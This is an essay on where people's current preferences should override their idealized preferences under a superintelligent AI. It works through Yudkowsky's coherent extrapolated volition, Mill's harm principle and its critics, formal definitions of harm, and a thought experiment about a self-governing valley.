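# The harm principle and spillovers: where people's current preferences should rule under a superintelligent AI

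## Current wishes, idealized wishes and the need for a boundary

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human or human organization at nearly all intellectual work. Whoever builds one will have to decide what it should aim at. One family of answers is to aim at idealized preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew more, reasoned better and had reflected longer. An AI that acted only on those could overrule people's current preferences, meaning what they actually want now, mistakes included, even in matters as personal as where they live or whom they marry. A protected domain guards against this. It is a set of choices in which current preferences decide even where idealized preferences differ. Marking out such a domain requires separating choices that concern only the chooser from choices that concern other people, and philosophers and economists disagreed about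 how to do that long before anyone thought of AI.

### What a person wants and what she would want

A woman wants to buy a house by a river and put her workshop in the cellar, not knowing that the cellar floods every spring. She currently prefers the river house, but if she knew about the flooding, she would choose the house up the hill. The gap between her current and idealized wishes is small here, since a single fact would close it and she would probably thank whoever told her. The gap widens as we imagine more improvements. After a year of thinking, she might give up the workshop and move near her sister. After fifty years of growing up, she might want something that she would now find baffling. These conflicting wishes are all, in some sense, what she "would want".

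*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) turned this gap into a proposal for what a superintelligence should do. In its opening case, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there. It is in box B. Fred's decision is for A, but what Yudkowsky calls his "volition" is for B, because he would ask for B if he knew where the diamond was. A helper who knows Fred's volition still has to decide how to treat him. It could tell him where the diamond is, open both boxes, hand him B unasked, secretly move the diamond into A, or let him choose wrongly so that he is more careful next time.

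Extrapolated volition is the proposal that an AI work out people's idealized preferences and act on them. In Yudkowsky's version, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI would model human minds and estimate how their wishes would change under four improvements:

- They know more, as when Fred learns where the diamond is.
- They think faster, and also better. With another week's thought, a person might drop an elaborate plan for a simple one.
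- They are more the people they wish they were. Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified at himself once the hatred faded, so the murder is not part of his volition.
- They have grown up farther together. The AI extrapolates people who talk and argue with one another, not a person alone in a padded cell.

The AI would then act where the results agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, likewise has the AI do what people would want only to the extent that most existing humans would predictably want the same things. Yudkowsky weighs the strength and clarity of wishes as well as the number of people who hold them, so a strong and clear wish of 10% of humanity could block a weak and muddled wish of 60%. He also proposes to discount wishes by "distance", roughly how hard it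 would be to explain them to the person today. Distance should weaken a "do this" much faster than a "don't". For example, if our remote future selves turn out to prize cheesecake for reasons we cannot follow, the AI should perhaps stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but not fill anyone's life with them.

Yudkowsky hoped that humanity's extrapolated wishes would settle on background rules, something like new laws of nature and few enough for people to learn, and "not optimize every detail of individual lives". He guessed that people would want emergency first aid for their civilization and to decide the rest themselves. But he left these hopes out of the initial design. They are forecasts of what the extrapolation would produce. If it produced something more intrusive, the only remaining check would be a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can switch the AI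 off.

One of Yudkowsky's readers was uncomfortable with this and asked, in effect, for a protected domain in which people have power over themselves, whatever the extrapolated majority thinks. Yudkowsky refused. He answered that programmers who wrote a bill of rights into the AI would be taking over the world, and that if he wrote down ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong. He also argued that a collective process can later decide to give every individual a separate domain, but a system that starts with separate domains has no way to rewrite the rules by which they interact, so a mistake in the first partition would be permanent.

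The reversibility argument is a good one against a permanent border, but it has less force against a border that people can redraw later. Programmers also cannot avoid deciding some things in advance, as Yudkowsky concedes, because they must choose whose minds to extrapolate and by what method. His argument does show that a badly drawn domain could do lasting damage.

### Why current preferences should rule anywhere at all

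Self-direction is one reason not to simply give the woman the house on the hill, even if she would want it. Liberals generally hold that we should respect a person's will, and in *Respect for what?* the philosopher Kalle Grill asks which part of it they mean. In one of his examples, a vegetarian picks up a beef wrap by mistake. His colleague has good reason to step in, but it would be somewhat disrespectful of her to take the wrap off his tray and put a hummus one there. To isolate what is wrong with that, Grill imagines that there are two hummus wraps and that the man, who is indifferent between them, takes the one on the left. If his colleague swaps it for the one on the right, he loses nothing that he prefers and is no worse off, but she has still failed to respect him, so choices count in their own right.

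Grill argues that preferences count as well as choices, even when the person hasn't made a choice. Grill imagines lending a jacket to a hiker who always prefers trendy jackets to windproof ones but regards the choice of jacket as the lender's. The windproof jacket would serve her better, but her preference gives the lender some reason to lend her the trendy one. The economist Robert Sugden disagrees, at least for public policy. He would respect only choices, because people's preferences shift with irrelevant features of the situation and because most people identify with the self that acts. Grill replies that only a reflective self can identify with anything, and that such a self has no reason to side with choices alone, because it knows how many of its choices rest on mistakes.

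Grill gives extra weight to "true" preferences, which are much more modest than the idealized preferences of CEV. They are the preferences a person already has, minus those that must go so that the rest can all be satisfied together in the actual world. The weaker ones go first, with strength measured by what the person would sacrifice for them. Suppose the woman would pay $20,000 extra to live by the river and $30,000 extra for a dry workshop. Weighing her actual preferences favours the hill by $10,000. If only her true preferences count, the river preference drops out and the hill is favoured by the full $30,000. Neither calculation requires imagining a wiser version of her. Grill rejects full information as a standard because a person could always learn more facts, and any of them might change her, until the preferences were somebody else's. His argument therefore supports small corrections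 to people's preferences, but offers little support for acting on the views they would hold after fifty imagined years.

He also doubts that any principle settles how to trade off the three objects of respect. Even when overriding a choice is right, something of moral value can be lost. These points support weighing choices and preferences against each other everywhere, but a protected area in which current preferences always win needs further support.

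Some of that support comes from the fallibility of extrapolation. Yudkowsky himself would not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because humans guess unreliably and have a strong urge to meddle in other people's lives "for their own good". If Fred says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree", that settles it. Yudkowsky does not extend this rule to superintelligences, which might predict far better and need not share the urge. But even a superintelligence would find no single answer if a person's future wishes depend on chance events. The people affected also could not tell whether a long-distance extrapolation was wise or mistaken, since by definition they would find it incomprehensible. A protected domain limits how much of their lives a mistaken extrapolation can affect.

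Legitimacy would remain a separate question even if extrapolation were perfect. Yudkowsky would not believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred protested. He also says that a CEV would have "no moral authority" and that he would not be obliged to change his mind if he disagreed with it. An AI could correctly predict that the woman will one day be glad of the hill house and still not have her permission to cancel the purchase.

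The hardest case for letting current preferences rule is a fatal mistake. Yudkowsky imagines a genie that tries to warn Fred that his wish is dangerous and then, when Fred angrily orders it to stop arguing, grants the wish. He sees little moral difference between that and shooting Fred. This objection is weaker than it looks, because following people's current preferences can require intervening. Grill discusses John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge, with no time for a warning. The man wants to cross, but he wants much more not to fall into the river, so his current preferences favour seizing him. They stop favouring it if he wrongly believes that crossing is the only way to save his family. Then the only reason to hold him back is what he would want if his mistake were corrected. A superintelligence could usually correct the mistake by telling him the truth,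 but if he didn't believe it, a protected domain of current preferences would mean letting him cross.

### The two-part rule and what it leaves open

Put together, these reasons suggest a rule with two parts. Inside the protected domain, current preferences decide. Outside it, idealized preferences decide.

The rule as stated allows almost any arrangement, including an empty domain, which gives plain extrapolated volition, and a domain containing every choice, in which case idealized preferences never count. Choices also don't come already sorted into those inside the domain and those outside it. Suppose the woman buys the river house and builds a flood wall that diverts water onto her neighbour's field. She can accurately describe this as a decision about her own home, and the neighbour can just as accurately describe it as a decision about his field.

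The boundary needs a standard that doesn't depend on preferences. If it depends on idealized preferences, the domain lasts only as long as it is consistent with them, and people's current wishes have no protection from the idealized preferences it was meant to restrain. The woman and her neighbour will each claim the water if the boundary depends on current preferences. The best-known candidate for a separate standard is Mill's harm principle, which permits the use of power over a competent adult against his or her will only to prevent harm to others.

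### A valley of 10,000 people

In an imaginary valley, 10,000 residents want to live by their present wishes. They farm, build, worship and bring up children as they see fit, and they make their own mistakes. A superintelligence runs the rest of the world according to idealized preferences. The border could simply follow the ridge if nothing ever crossed it, but a good deal would cross it in both directions.

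| What crosses | Out of the valley | Into the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | Wood stoves foul the air of the next town | Dust from vast building works settles on the fields |
| Prices | Residents buy up a scarce medicine and others pay more | Cheap machine-made cloth ruins the valley's weavers |
| Disapproval | The way residents raise their children appals outsiders | Life outside scandalizes the valley's devout |
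| Claims on resources | Residents want a share of unowned land or ore | Outsiders want the metal under the valley floor |
| Dangerous technology | Someone breeds a pathogen in a shed | A device arrives without the safeguards that outsiders rely on |
| Ideas | A creed from the valley wins converts outside | Arguments that a superintelligence composed change what residents want |

Economists use "spillover" or "externality" for a good or bad effect of one party's choice on another that had no say in it. Few people would treat the pathogen as a private matter, but few would take away the residents' right to run their lives because they bid up the price of a medicine. Yet someone who needs that medicine may suffer more from the price than the next town does from the smoke, so the size of an effect cannot be all that matters. Ideas raise a separate difficulty, because arguments from outside alter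 the current preferences that the domain is supposed to protect.

A rule that counted every effect that crossed the valley's border would leave the residents very little to decide, and perhaps nothing if, as some argue, no choice is purely private. Yudkowsky once wanted to forbid even the smallest effect on a person without consent, but he gave up the idea because he thought much of human life would disappear along with such effects. He also points out that "their own wishes" is an unclear standard for some people, such as infants, who do not want to become adults even though their parents want it for them. Since the valley will have infants, the border around it cannot be the only one that matters.

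### Where AI developers already draw the line

Companies that build AI systems face a small version of the problem whenever a user asks for help with something risky. On 21 January 2026, according to Lawfare, Anthropic released *Claude's Constitution*, a long statement of how it wants its Claude models to think and behave. The document distinguishes the people whose instructions Claude should follow from others whose interests it should still consider. Under the constitution, users have a right to decide things "within their own life and purview". If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks unwise, Claude can voice its concerns and should then try to fix it the user's way. When Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests.

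When the danger is to the user, Anthropic wants Claude to give weight to the user's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic, though it finds it difficult to say how much latitude users should have. In one case it applies a test of idealized preferences to the user's own life, by allowing Claude to let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection. This approach is closer to Grill's weighing than to a domain where the user's current preferences always rule.

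The general goals that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, sets for its models distinguish less between harm to users and harm to others. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public account of how its models should behave, includes the goal of preventing serious harm "to users or others", with the same wording for both. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, repeats the goal. The main changes listed for the August 2026 revision in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern teenagers, false premises and candour about what the models can do. The more specific rules did separate the two kinds of harm, at least in early 2025. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the commentator thezvi, lists that version's headings, which put self-harm under one rule and illicit behaviour under another. Still, as the general goal is worded, a serious enough danger to the user alone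 is reason for the model to hold back, and the harm principle would not allow a government to do the same to a competent adult.

Both companies describe intentions, and both say that their models do not always live up to them. The stakes are also lower than in the valley. Anthropic can leave the meaning of "purview" to Claude's judgement without much harm, because a user whom Claude turns down can usually look for help elsewhere. In the valley, where a superintelligence runs everything beyond the ridge, the meaning of that word would determine which decisions the residents keep.

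## Mill's harm principle and what counts as self-regarding

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill says explicitly that the harm principle rules out using power over adults for their own good, whether physical or moral. Power includes organized social punishment as well as the law, because Mill feared majority opinion at least as much as he feared legislators. It does not include advice, argument or pleading, so friends may tell the woman by the river as often as they like that her cellar floods. As the philosopher C. L. Ten points out in *Mill on Liberty* (1980), the principle covers only people "in the maturity of their faculties". Mill excluded children and also whole societies that he considered "backward", though few people would defend the second exclusion now.

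The principle depends on a distinction between self-regarding conduct, which concerns the chooser's own interests, and other-regarding conduct, which concerns the interests of others. Mill counted conduct as self-regarding if it affects only the chooser "directly, and in the first instance", even if it then affects other people through the chooser. He also included conduct that affects others with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". A boxing match between willing adults is therefore self-regarding for the two of them, even if one is injured, but a sale in which the seller lies about the goods is not.

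Mill allows other people to react to self-regarding conduct, sometimes harshly. They may avoid a man whose habits disgust them, warn their friends about him and do favours for others instead, but they may not set out to make him suffer as a punishment. Losing friends can hurt more than a fine, so a person may still suffer badly for conduct that Mill leaves him free to choose.

### Why critics say that nothing is self-regarding

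Mill put the best-known objection to his principle into his own fourth chapter. It runs as follows:

1. No person is "an entirely isolated being".
2. Anyone who does himself serious or lasting damage therefore affects others. If he wastes his property, he hurts the people who lived off it and shrinks the community's resources. If he ruins his health or his mind, he fails those who depend on him and may become a burden to them. Even if he does neither, his example may corrupt those who see it.
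3. Society has jurisdiction over any conduct that damages the interests of others. (Mill himself holds this.)
4. So society has jurisdiction over every choice of any importance.

In *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873), the lawyer James Fitzjames Stephen objected to Mill's division between self-regarding acts and acts that affect others, arguing that every act affects, or may affect, both the agent and other people. He compared the division to sorting acts into those that happen in time and those that happen in space, when every act happens in both. Stephen also held a rival view, in which liberty means ordered liberty, as Liberty Fund's *Stephen’s Critique of Mill’s Idea of Liberty* explains.

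Mill's critics also asked why society should protect children from themselves but not adults who are just as foolish. This was an argument for interfering even when conduct damages only the agent, whereas Stephen denied that there was any such conduct.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. Mill's disciple John Morley tried to do so by ignoring remote effects and the good that a person fails to do while busy with something else. But as Ten observes, many effects of private conduct are of neither kind. A neighbour who finds someone's habits revolting, for example, is affected at once. If the argument fails, it must be because the third premise is wrong, and only some of the effects people have on one another give society jurisdiction.

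### Duties to particular people

Mill himself narrows the third premise. He admits that a person who damages himself can seriously affect those close to him and, to a lesser degree, society at large. But he still counts the conduct as self-regarding unless the person breaks "a distinct and assignable obligation" to someone, fails in a definite duty to the public, or causes definite damage or a definite risk of it. Mill would punish nobody simply for being drunk, but he would punish a policeman for being drunk on duty. A man who drinks away money he owes wrongs his creditors by failing to pay them, and he would wrong them just as much if he put the money into a prudent investment instead.

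Mill calls the remaining effects "constructive" injury. A drinker who pays his debts and holds no public post might have been a more useful citizen sober. Mill thinks society can bear that loss for the sake of freedom, particularly since it had the drinker's whole childhood to teach him good sense. To the objection that the drinker sets a bad example, Mill replies that people who see the vice also see the misery that follows. This is his weakest answer, since the misery often comes decades later or in private.

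The test works well where people already agree on what they owe one another, but it helps less where they don't. Suppose a community declares that every adult owes it a duty to stay healthy for the harvest. Every drink then threatens a definite duty to the public. Mill objects to punishing people for failing to provide benefits that society "does not pretend it has a right to exact", but this community does claim such a right. He needs some limit on which obligations a society may create, and the test doesn't provide one by itself.

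### Interests, reasons and perceptible damage

John Rees's *A Re-Reading of Mill on Liberty* (1960) made Mill's answer more general by distinguishing between affecting people and affecting their interests. Whether something affects a person can depend on how sensitive he is, but whether it affects his interests depends on standards about what matters and what he can legitimately expect from others. A man who cannot bear the colour of his neighbour's door is affected by it, but he has no interest at stake. On this reading, Stephen showed only that all conduct has effects, which Mill could accept.

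The problem with Rees's reading is that it makes interests depend on social recognition. In a town that recognizes parents' interest in choosing their children's spouses, a daughter who marries for love damages her parents' interests, and the town may stop her. The philosopher Richard Wollheim called the resulting principle conservative and relativistic, because liberty could grow only after the majority's norms had changed and would differ from one society to the next. Mill wrote *On Liberty* largely to protect people from those norms. Ted Honderich tried to repair the reading by asking what people's interests ought to be according to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. But then, as Ten notes, the harm principle is redundant, because Mill could have applied the test of happiness directly. Ten also doubts that Mill drew Rees's distinction,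 since Mill uses "affects", "concerns" and "interests" interchangeably.

Ten's own solution is to read Mill as ruling out certain reasons for interfering with conduct, instead of looking for a special class of acts. The excluded reasons are that the conduct is bad for the agent, that others dislike it, and that others think it immoral. Preventing harm to others is always a relevant reason. Ten argues that the majority's disgust is therefore no reason to restrict pornography, but that if reading it caused sexual crime, Mill would accept that as a reason, and the debate would depend on the evidence. The judge Lord Devlin asked what sort of society it would be if half the population got drunk every night. On Ten's reading, Mill can answer that such a society might well have good reason to restrict drinking, though the reason would be the damage to others and not the sinfulness of drink.

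This reply holds even if every act affects somebody, which makes it the best answer to Stephen. But a protected domain needs a defined set of choices, and a filter on reasons does not provide one. If someone could find a genuine harm to others behind each of a person's choices, Ten's principle would protect none of them. The principle is also easy to evade, since an official who disapproves of drinkers can cite the cost of their hospital beds. Mill saw this danger, and would rather have society punish adults openly for their own sake than pretend to be protecting their usefulness to others.

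The political theorist Jonathan Riley (1998), in *Mill on Liberty*, tries to keep a real class of self-regarding acts by defining harm more tightly. Harm, on his reading, is "perceptible damage" that a person suffers against his or her wishes. It includes injury, confinement, financial loss, a ruined reputation and broken promises, but not mere dislike. People who shun a drunkard choose to lose his company, so he hasn't harmed them. Riley also requires, as Rees's reading did not, that the damage exist independently of any rights that the majority recognizes. Otherwise a society could grant everyone a right never to see a heretic and then count seeing one as an injury.

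Riley accepts that we cannot classify acts by their names. Whether "getting drunk" is self-regarding depends on the circumstances, since getting drunk at home alone differs from getting drunk while serving as a police officer. That seems right, and it means that a simple list of permitted activities could not define the border of a protected domain. The definition also has a difficulty. A son's drinking may make his mother ill with grief, which looks like perceptible damage against her wishes. To exclude it, Riley must rely on Mill's word "directly" and on the view that distress at somebody's private conduct is not itself harm. A later section discusses that view.

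The political philosopher John Gray, who first defended Mill and later turned against him, raised the deeper objection that people's conceptions of harm depend on their moral outlooks, so the harm principle cannot settle disputes between people whose outlooks differ. A devout parent may think that a teacher who leads a child out of the faith has done worse than break the child's arm. Riley responds by appealing to his definition of harm. People with very different moralities can all perceive a broken arm, a lost wage or a locked door without sharing a theory of the good life.

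This answers part of Gray's objection. Nearly everyone recognizes a large core of damage, and a principle that covered only this core would still rule out a great deal of meddling. But the devout parent will reply that the damage to the child's soul is real, just harder to see. Counting only perceptible damage means deciding not to act on such claims. That may be a good decision for people who have to live together, but it is not neutral between their outlooks.

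### Worse off than what?

However harm is defined, it involves making someone worse off than in some baseline situation. The obvious baselines are how the person was before, how he would otherwise have been, and what others owed him. Judging the same event against each of them can lead to three different verdicts.

In the river house example, the neighbour harvested 80 sacks of grain last year. The weather has been better this year, and he would have harvested 100 if the woman had not built her flood wall, but the wall pushes water onto his lower field and he harvests 90. Years ago the two households agreed that each could build on its own bank as long as the other's land stayed dry enough to yield 90 sacks.

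| Baseline | Sacks at the baseline | Sacks harvested | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| How he was before | 80 | 90 | Better off by 10 |
| How he would otherwise have been | 100 | 90 | Worse off by 10 |
| What she owed him | 90 | 90 | Neither |

Comparing people with how they were before is a poor test of harm when their situation was already changing. If a doctor slows a fatal disease, the patient still gets sicker, but the doctor hasn't harmed him. A thief who intercepts a worker's wages on payday has clearly harmed him, even though the worker is no poorer than he was the day before.

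Comparing people with how they would otherwise have been gets both of these cases right, but it fails when a second cause would have produced the same harm. Suppose a man poisons a traveller's flask, and an accomplice would have done it if he hadn't. The traveller would have died either way, so on this baseline the poisoner did him no harm. The result also depends on what the woman would otherwise have done. Her wall left her neighbour with a harvest of 90 sacks. That is 20 more than if she had built a taller wall, but 30 fewer than if she had spent the money on draining his field. Unless we specify which alternative to use, failing to do someone a favour can look like harming him.

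Measuring harm against what people were owed avoids these puzzles. The poisoner owed the traveller a safe drink, and the woman did not owe her neighbour free drainage. But this test requires knowing what people owe one another. The two households had an agreement that settled it. Without one, we would need to know whether she has a right to keep the river out of her cellar or he has a right to keep it off his field, which is what they were quarrelling about.

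### Harm as a wrongful setback

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg built the last of these baselines into his definition of harm. In *Harm to Others* (1984), the first volume of *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*, he held that harm, for the purposes of the harm principle, is a wrongful setback to a person's interests. Both the setback and the wrong are required. If a better player takes someone's place on a team, she sets back his interests without wronging him. If a trespasser crosses a field and leaves no trace, he wrongs the owner without setting back her interests. For Feinberg, one person wrongs another by violating their rights without justification or excuse, and a person who freely consented to the risk has no complaint.

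Critics object that this definition requires a theory of rights before anyone can apply the harm principle. They argue that we cannot tell whether the flood wall harmed the neighbour until we know his rights, and that once we know those, we hardly need the word "harm". A defender can reply that many rights, such as the right not to be poisoned, are hardly disputed, and that the definition gives clear results in those cases. But the boundary of the protected domain is hard to draw where rights are disputed, and whoever settled those rights would in effect draw it.

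Feinberg's definition is also a doubtful reading of Mill. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention*, a recent reply to the political theorist Mark Tunick, argues that violating someone's rights is sufficient for harm but not necessary. Mill says that people can be "hurtful to others" without violating any right, and that public opinion, but not the law, may then punish them. Since he lets even public opinion punish only what harms others, these hurts must be harms. Riley also finds Feinberg inconsistent. When Feinberg discusses protecting people from themselves, he uses "harm" for any setback to interests, even one a person willingly accepts, which makes it easier to say that interference prevents harm.

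Defining harm without rights also causes problems. Ten discusses the philosopher R. M. Hare's view that to harm someone is to act against his interests, and that interests reduce to desires. On this view, members of a minority would harm a fanatic who wants them gone merely by staying. Ten prefers to tie harm to the breach of rules that any society needs to survive, such as rules against violence, theft and breaking promises, a list he takes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Harm then doesn't depend on the majority's tastes, but it can still depend on which property rules a society has. Every society needs some, and many different sets would do. The neighbours on the river live under one set, and the verdict on the wall might change under another.

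### Formal definitions

Computer scientists met the same problems when they tried to define harm precisely enough for a machine to avoid it. Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson proposed a measure in *Counterfactual Harm* (2022). It compares what happened with what would have happened under a default action, and counts only the shortfall:

harm = expected value of max(0, utility under the default − actual utility)

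Gains to one person cannot cancel losses to another. Suppose 100 patients have a disease from which 50 would recover untreated. Drug A saves 30 of the other 50 and hurts nobody, so 80 survive. Drug B has an 80% chance of curing each patient and a 20% chance of killing them, whether or not they would have recovered untreated. About 80 patients survive with drug B too, but about 10 of those who die would have recovered untreated. An AI that looked only at survival rates would be indifferent between the drugs. If doing nothing is the default, drug B does harm and drug A does none. Richens and his colleagues let the designer decide how heavily an AI should weigh such harm against benefits.

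In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern defined harm differently. Roughly, an act harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than both a default level of well-being and the outcome an alternative act would have caused. They use a theory of actual causation instead of asking what would have happened otherwise, so they can say that the first poisoner caused the traveller's death even though the accomplice was waiting. In a companion paper, *Quantifying Harm*, they showed that adding up everyone's expected harm can give unacceptable answers, for instance by hiding how unevenly the harm falls.

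Eleni Straitouri, Suhas Thejaswi and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez (2024) applied the counterfactual idea to software that helps people make decisions by narrowing their options. Such software harms a user who would have chosen correctly alone but chooses wrongly with its help. The default is easy to identify here because people can decide unaided, but the flood wall has no such obvious default. The formal definitions show where a choice of default enters and what follows from it, but whoever uses them still has to choose the default.

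### Risk and small contributions

Mill's test covers a definite risk of damage as well as damage itself. The drunk policeman deserves punishment even if no thief comes by that night. But almost everything carries some risk. Suppose the valley has 4,000 households, and each evening a lit candle has a one-in-a-million chance of burning down the house next door. If every household lights one candle on 250 evenings a year, they light a million candles, and one neighbouring house burns down a year on average. If any risk to others made an act other-regarding, lighting a candle would be society's business, and Stephen's objection would apply again.

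Some threshold is therefore necessary, and "definite" doesn't supply one. A sensible threshold would depend on how likely and how bad the damage would be, and on what people lose if they have to stop. Mill's own examples suggest that society can often reduce a risk without forbidding the act. Riley recounts that Mill would let people buy poison, which has innocent uses, but have the seller record the buyer's name and stated purpose. Mill would also let the law penalize a man for getting drunk if he had already been convicted of violence while drunk. The risk he poses means that his drinking no longer counts as self-regarding, but other people could go on drinking because theirs still does.

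A different difficulty arises when many small contributions add up to one large harm. Suppose smoke from the valley's 4,000 wood stoves kills 40 people in the next town each winter. If deaths rise in proportion to smoke, each stove accounts for a hundredth of a death. Nobody in the town could perceive the effect of one stove, so a household might claim, using Riley's definition, that it does no perceptible damage. That claim fails because, on average, every 100 households together cause one death, and each is responsible for its part.

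Averages do not help if the smoke is deadly only when more than 3,000 stoves are burning. If one household put out its fire, 3,999 would still be burning and the same 40 people would die. Every household could truthfully say that the town would be no better off without its stove, so comparing the world with and without a single act misses the harm.

The solution is to judge the practice as a whole and then divide the burden of changing it. Mill's view supports this, because he thinks each person owes a share, fixed "on some equitable principle", of the work and sacrifice of protecting others from injury. The valley could ration firewood, draw lots for the right to burn it or pay 1,000 households to switch to another fuel, even though some of the fires this prevented would have been harmless on their own.

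Judging practices as a whole can go too far. If everyone in the valley chose to stay childless, the valley would die out, but a couple who stay childless while their neighbours raise large families harm nobody. Devlin's question about half the population getting drunk has the same weakness. Whether a practice harms others depends on how many people actually do it, or soon will, not on what would happen if everyone did. Conduct can thus move from self-regarding to other-regarding as more people take it up, so a household's stove may become the town's business because 3,000 other households chose to use one too.

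### Harm as a reason to interfere

Mill warns in his last chapter that although only damage to others can justify interference, it does not always do so. His example is people who lose a competition for a job or a prize, which a later section examines. On Riley's account, society first asks whether an act harms others and, if it does, then asks whether the benefits of interfering outweigh the costs, including the harm that interference itself does. Often they don't, and the person should remain free to act even though the act is other-regarding. Ten thinks even the first step may be too rigid, because if harm is understood as narrowly as Mill understands it, there may be good reasons to interfere other than preventing harm.

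The two-part rule can accommodate this, because idealized preferences may favour leaving people alone even outside the protected domain. Under a wide definition of harm, the residents of the valley would therefore not face constant interference, but they would keep many of their freedoms only for as long as idealized preferences favoured those freedoms.

Scholars still disagree about whether Mill's principle lets society restrict harmless conduct in order to prevent harm. In 1972, D. G. Brown proposed a reading on which society may interfere only with conduct that causes harm, which *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* calls the harm-causation reading. In 1979, David Lyons defended the general-prevention reading, on which society may interfere with any conduct if doing so prevents harm. Lyons's reading explains why Mill would compel people to testify in court or to rescue someone when they easily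 can. An angler who keeps fishing while a stranger drowns nearby has not obviously caused the drowning, but making him help would prevent it.

Tunick revived the first reading in 2024. His main evidence is Mill's 1870 testimony to a Royal Commission on the Contagious Diseases Acts, which tried to limit venereal disease by restricting prostitutes. Mill objected that it was men who infected their unsuspecting wives. Tunick infers that society may interfere only with the proximate cause of harm, meaning the last responsible agent before the damage. The reply quotes Mill against him. Mill said that if the state was going to examine anyone, it should examine men as well as women, so he did not limit interference to the men. He preferred to target the men partly because he thought examinations degraded women more. In an 1868 letter, he also wanted stronger action against receivers of stolen goods,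 even though they do not commit the theft themselves.

These passages count heavily against Tunick's narrow version. But, as conceded in the reply, they do not establish the general-prevention reading, because receivers and instigators still contribute to the harm indirectly. A middle view would allow interference with anyone who is part of the chain of events leading to harm. The unhelpful angler is the hard case for this view, since he fails to help but does nothing to cause the drowning.

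These readings would have very different consequences for the valley. Suppose the next town suffers an epidemic that the valley did not cause, and the only doctor who can treat it lives in the valley and wants to stay home. The town must leave her alone if people can be coerced only for causing harm, but it may fetch her by force if preventing harm is enough. Mill says in *Utilitarianism* that to save a life it may be a duty to kidnap the only qualified doctor and make him work. Ten takes the prevention reading but looks for a limit, because without one it could justify the philosopher John Harris's "survival lottery", in which society kills randomly chosen people so that their organs can save a larger number of patients. In Mill's examples, the people forced to help lose little and soon return to their lives, while the harm they prevent is grave. Ten infers that Mill would not ask anyone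 to sacrifice more than each person helped stands to gain. Under that limit, the doctor might owe the town some weeks of her time but not her life.

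## Offence, distress and preferences about other people's lives

People outside the valley can object to how the residents live even when no smoke, flood or infection crosses the ridge. Suppose the residents keep pigs, slaughter them every autumn and eat the meat. Four outsiders object:

- A farmer has to drive past the pens to reach the market and cannot avoid the stench. For him the pigs are a nuisance.
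- A devout woman in a distant city lies awake because she knows that people in the valley eat an unclean animal. She has never seen or smelled the pens, so the bare knowledge is all that distresses her.
- A shopkeeper would prefer that nobody ate pork, but he seldom thinks about it and feels no distress. He simply has a preference about how others live.
- A vet believes that the pigs die in agony. She is concerned for a victim, and she would think the slaughter just as wrong if no human being minded it.

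According to Ten, the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff, a critic of Mill, held that the mere presence of a meat-eater may pain a principled vegetarian as much as a blow to the face. If that pain counts as a spillover, hardly anything the residents do is protected from interference, because someone will mind it.

### Mill on the bigot and the thief

Mill describes a religious bigot who, when accused of disregarding other people's religious feelings, replies that they disregard his by persisting in worship he finds abominable. Mill answers that there is "no parity" between a person's feeling for his own opinion and another person's offence at his holding it, just as there is none between an owner's desire to keep his purse and a thief's desire to take it.

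The comparison assumes part of what it should prove. We give the thief's desire less weight because we already know whose purse it is, but the bigot denies that his neighbour's worship is the neighbour's own business. Mill's examples support the argument better. He asks what would be wrong with a Muslim majority banning pork throughout its country. The majority's revulsion is sincere, and the ban would not be religious persecution, because nobody's religion makes eating pork a duty. Mill concludes that the only tenable objection is that the public has no business interfering with personal tastes. In the Spain of Mill's day, the law allowed only Catholic public worship, and most people sincerely thought any other kind impious. Protestants who reject Mill's objection have no good argument against that law. They could only say that they may persecute others because they are right, and that others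 may not persecute them because they are wrong.

These examples suggest an asymmetry that doesn't depend on ownership. Everyone can live by their own opinions at the same time. For example, the devout woman can refuse pork while the residents eat it. But if being offended by other people's opinions gave someone a veto, two groups that found each other's worship offensive could each forbid the other's, and in practice the stronger group would get its way.

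A single law can rest partly on offence and partly on real interests. Mill accepts that the law may suspend most work on one day a week, because if everyone worked on Sundays, they would do seven days' work for six days' wages. But he argues that this does not justify banning Sunday amusements, and that the only ground left is that they are religiously wrong, which he rejects as a reason for legislation.

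### No harm, or a small one?

On Ten's reading of Mill, distress like the devout woman's is not even a small harm, so there is nothing to weigh against the residents' freedom. The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire*, which reproduces a chapter of Ten's book, argues that if Mill had thought disgust harmed the person who felt it, he would have had to call eating pork other-regarding and weigh the disgust against the eater's freedom.

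Whether distress is a small harm or no harm matters for the valley. Suppose the pigs mildly upset all 8 billion people who live outside it, and each outsider's distress weighs a ten-thousandth as much as a resident's loss from giving up pork. The total distress then weighs as much as what 800,000 residents would lose, and the valley has 10,000. If distress is a small harm, it outweighs the residents' loss by 80 to 1, but if it is no harm, the number of people who feel it is irrelevant.

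Mill's conclusion is hard to reach on utilitarian grounds, since the woman's distress is real. Wollheim tried to do so by arguing that utilitarians must calculate as if nobody had yet adopted any moral attitudes, because otherwise an act could become wrong merely because enough people felt strongly that it was. Ten replies that this shows at most that the distress cannot make eating pork wrong. Punishing people for eating pork is a separate act with its own effects, and a utilitarian deciding whether to do it must count the relief it would bring to others. Ten concludes that Mill's defence of liberty is not wholly utilitarian.

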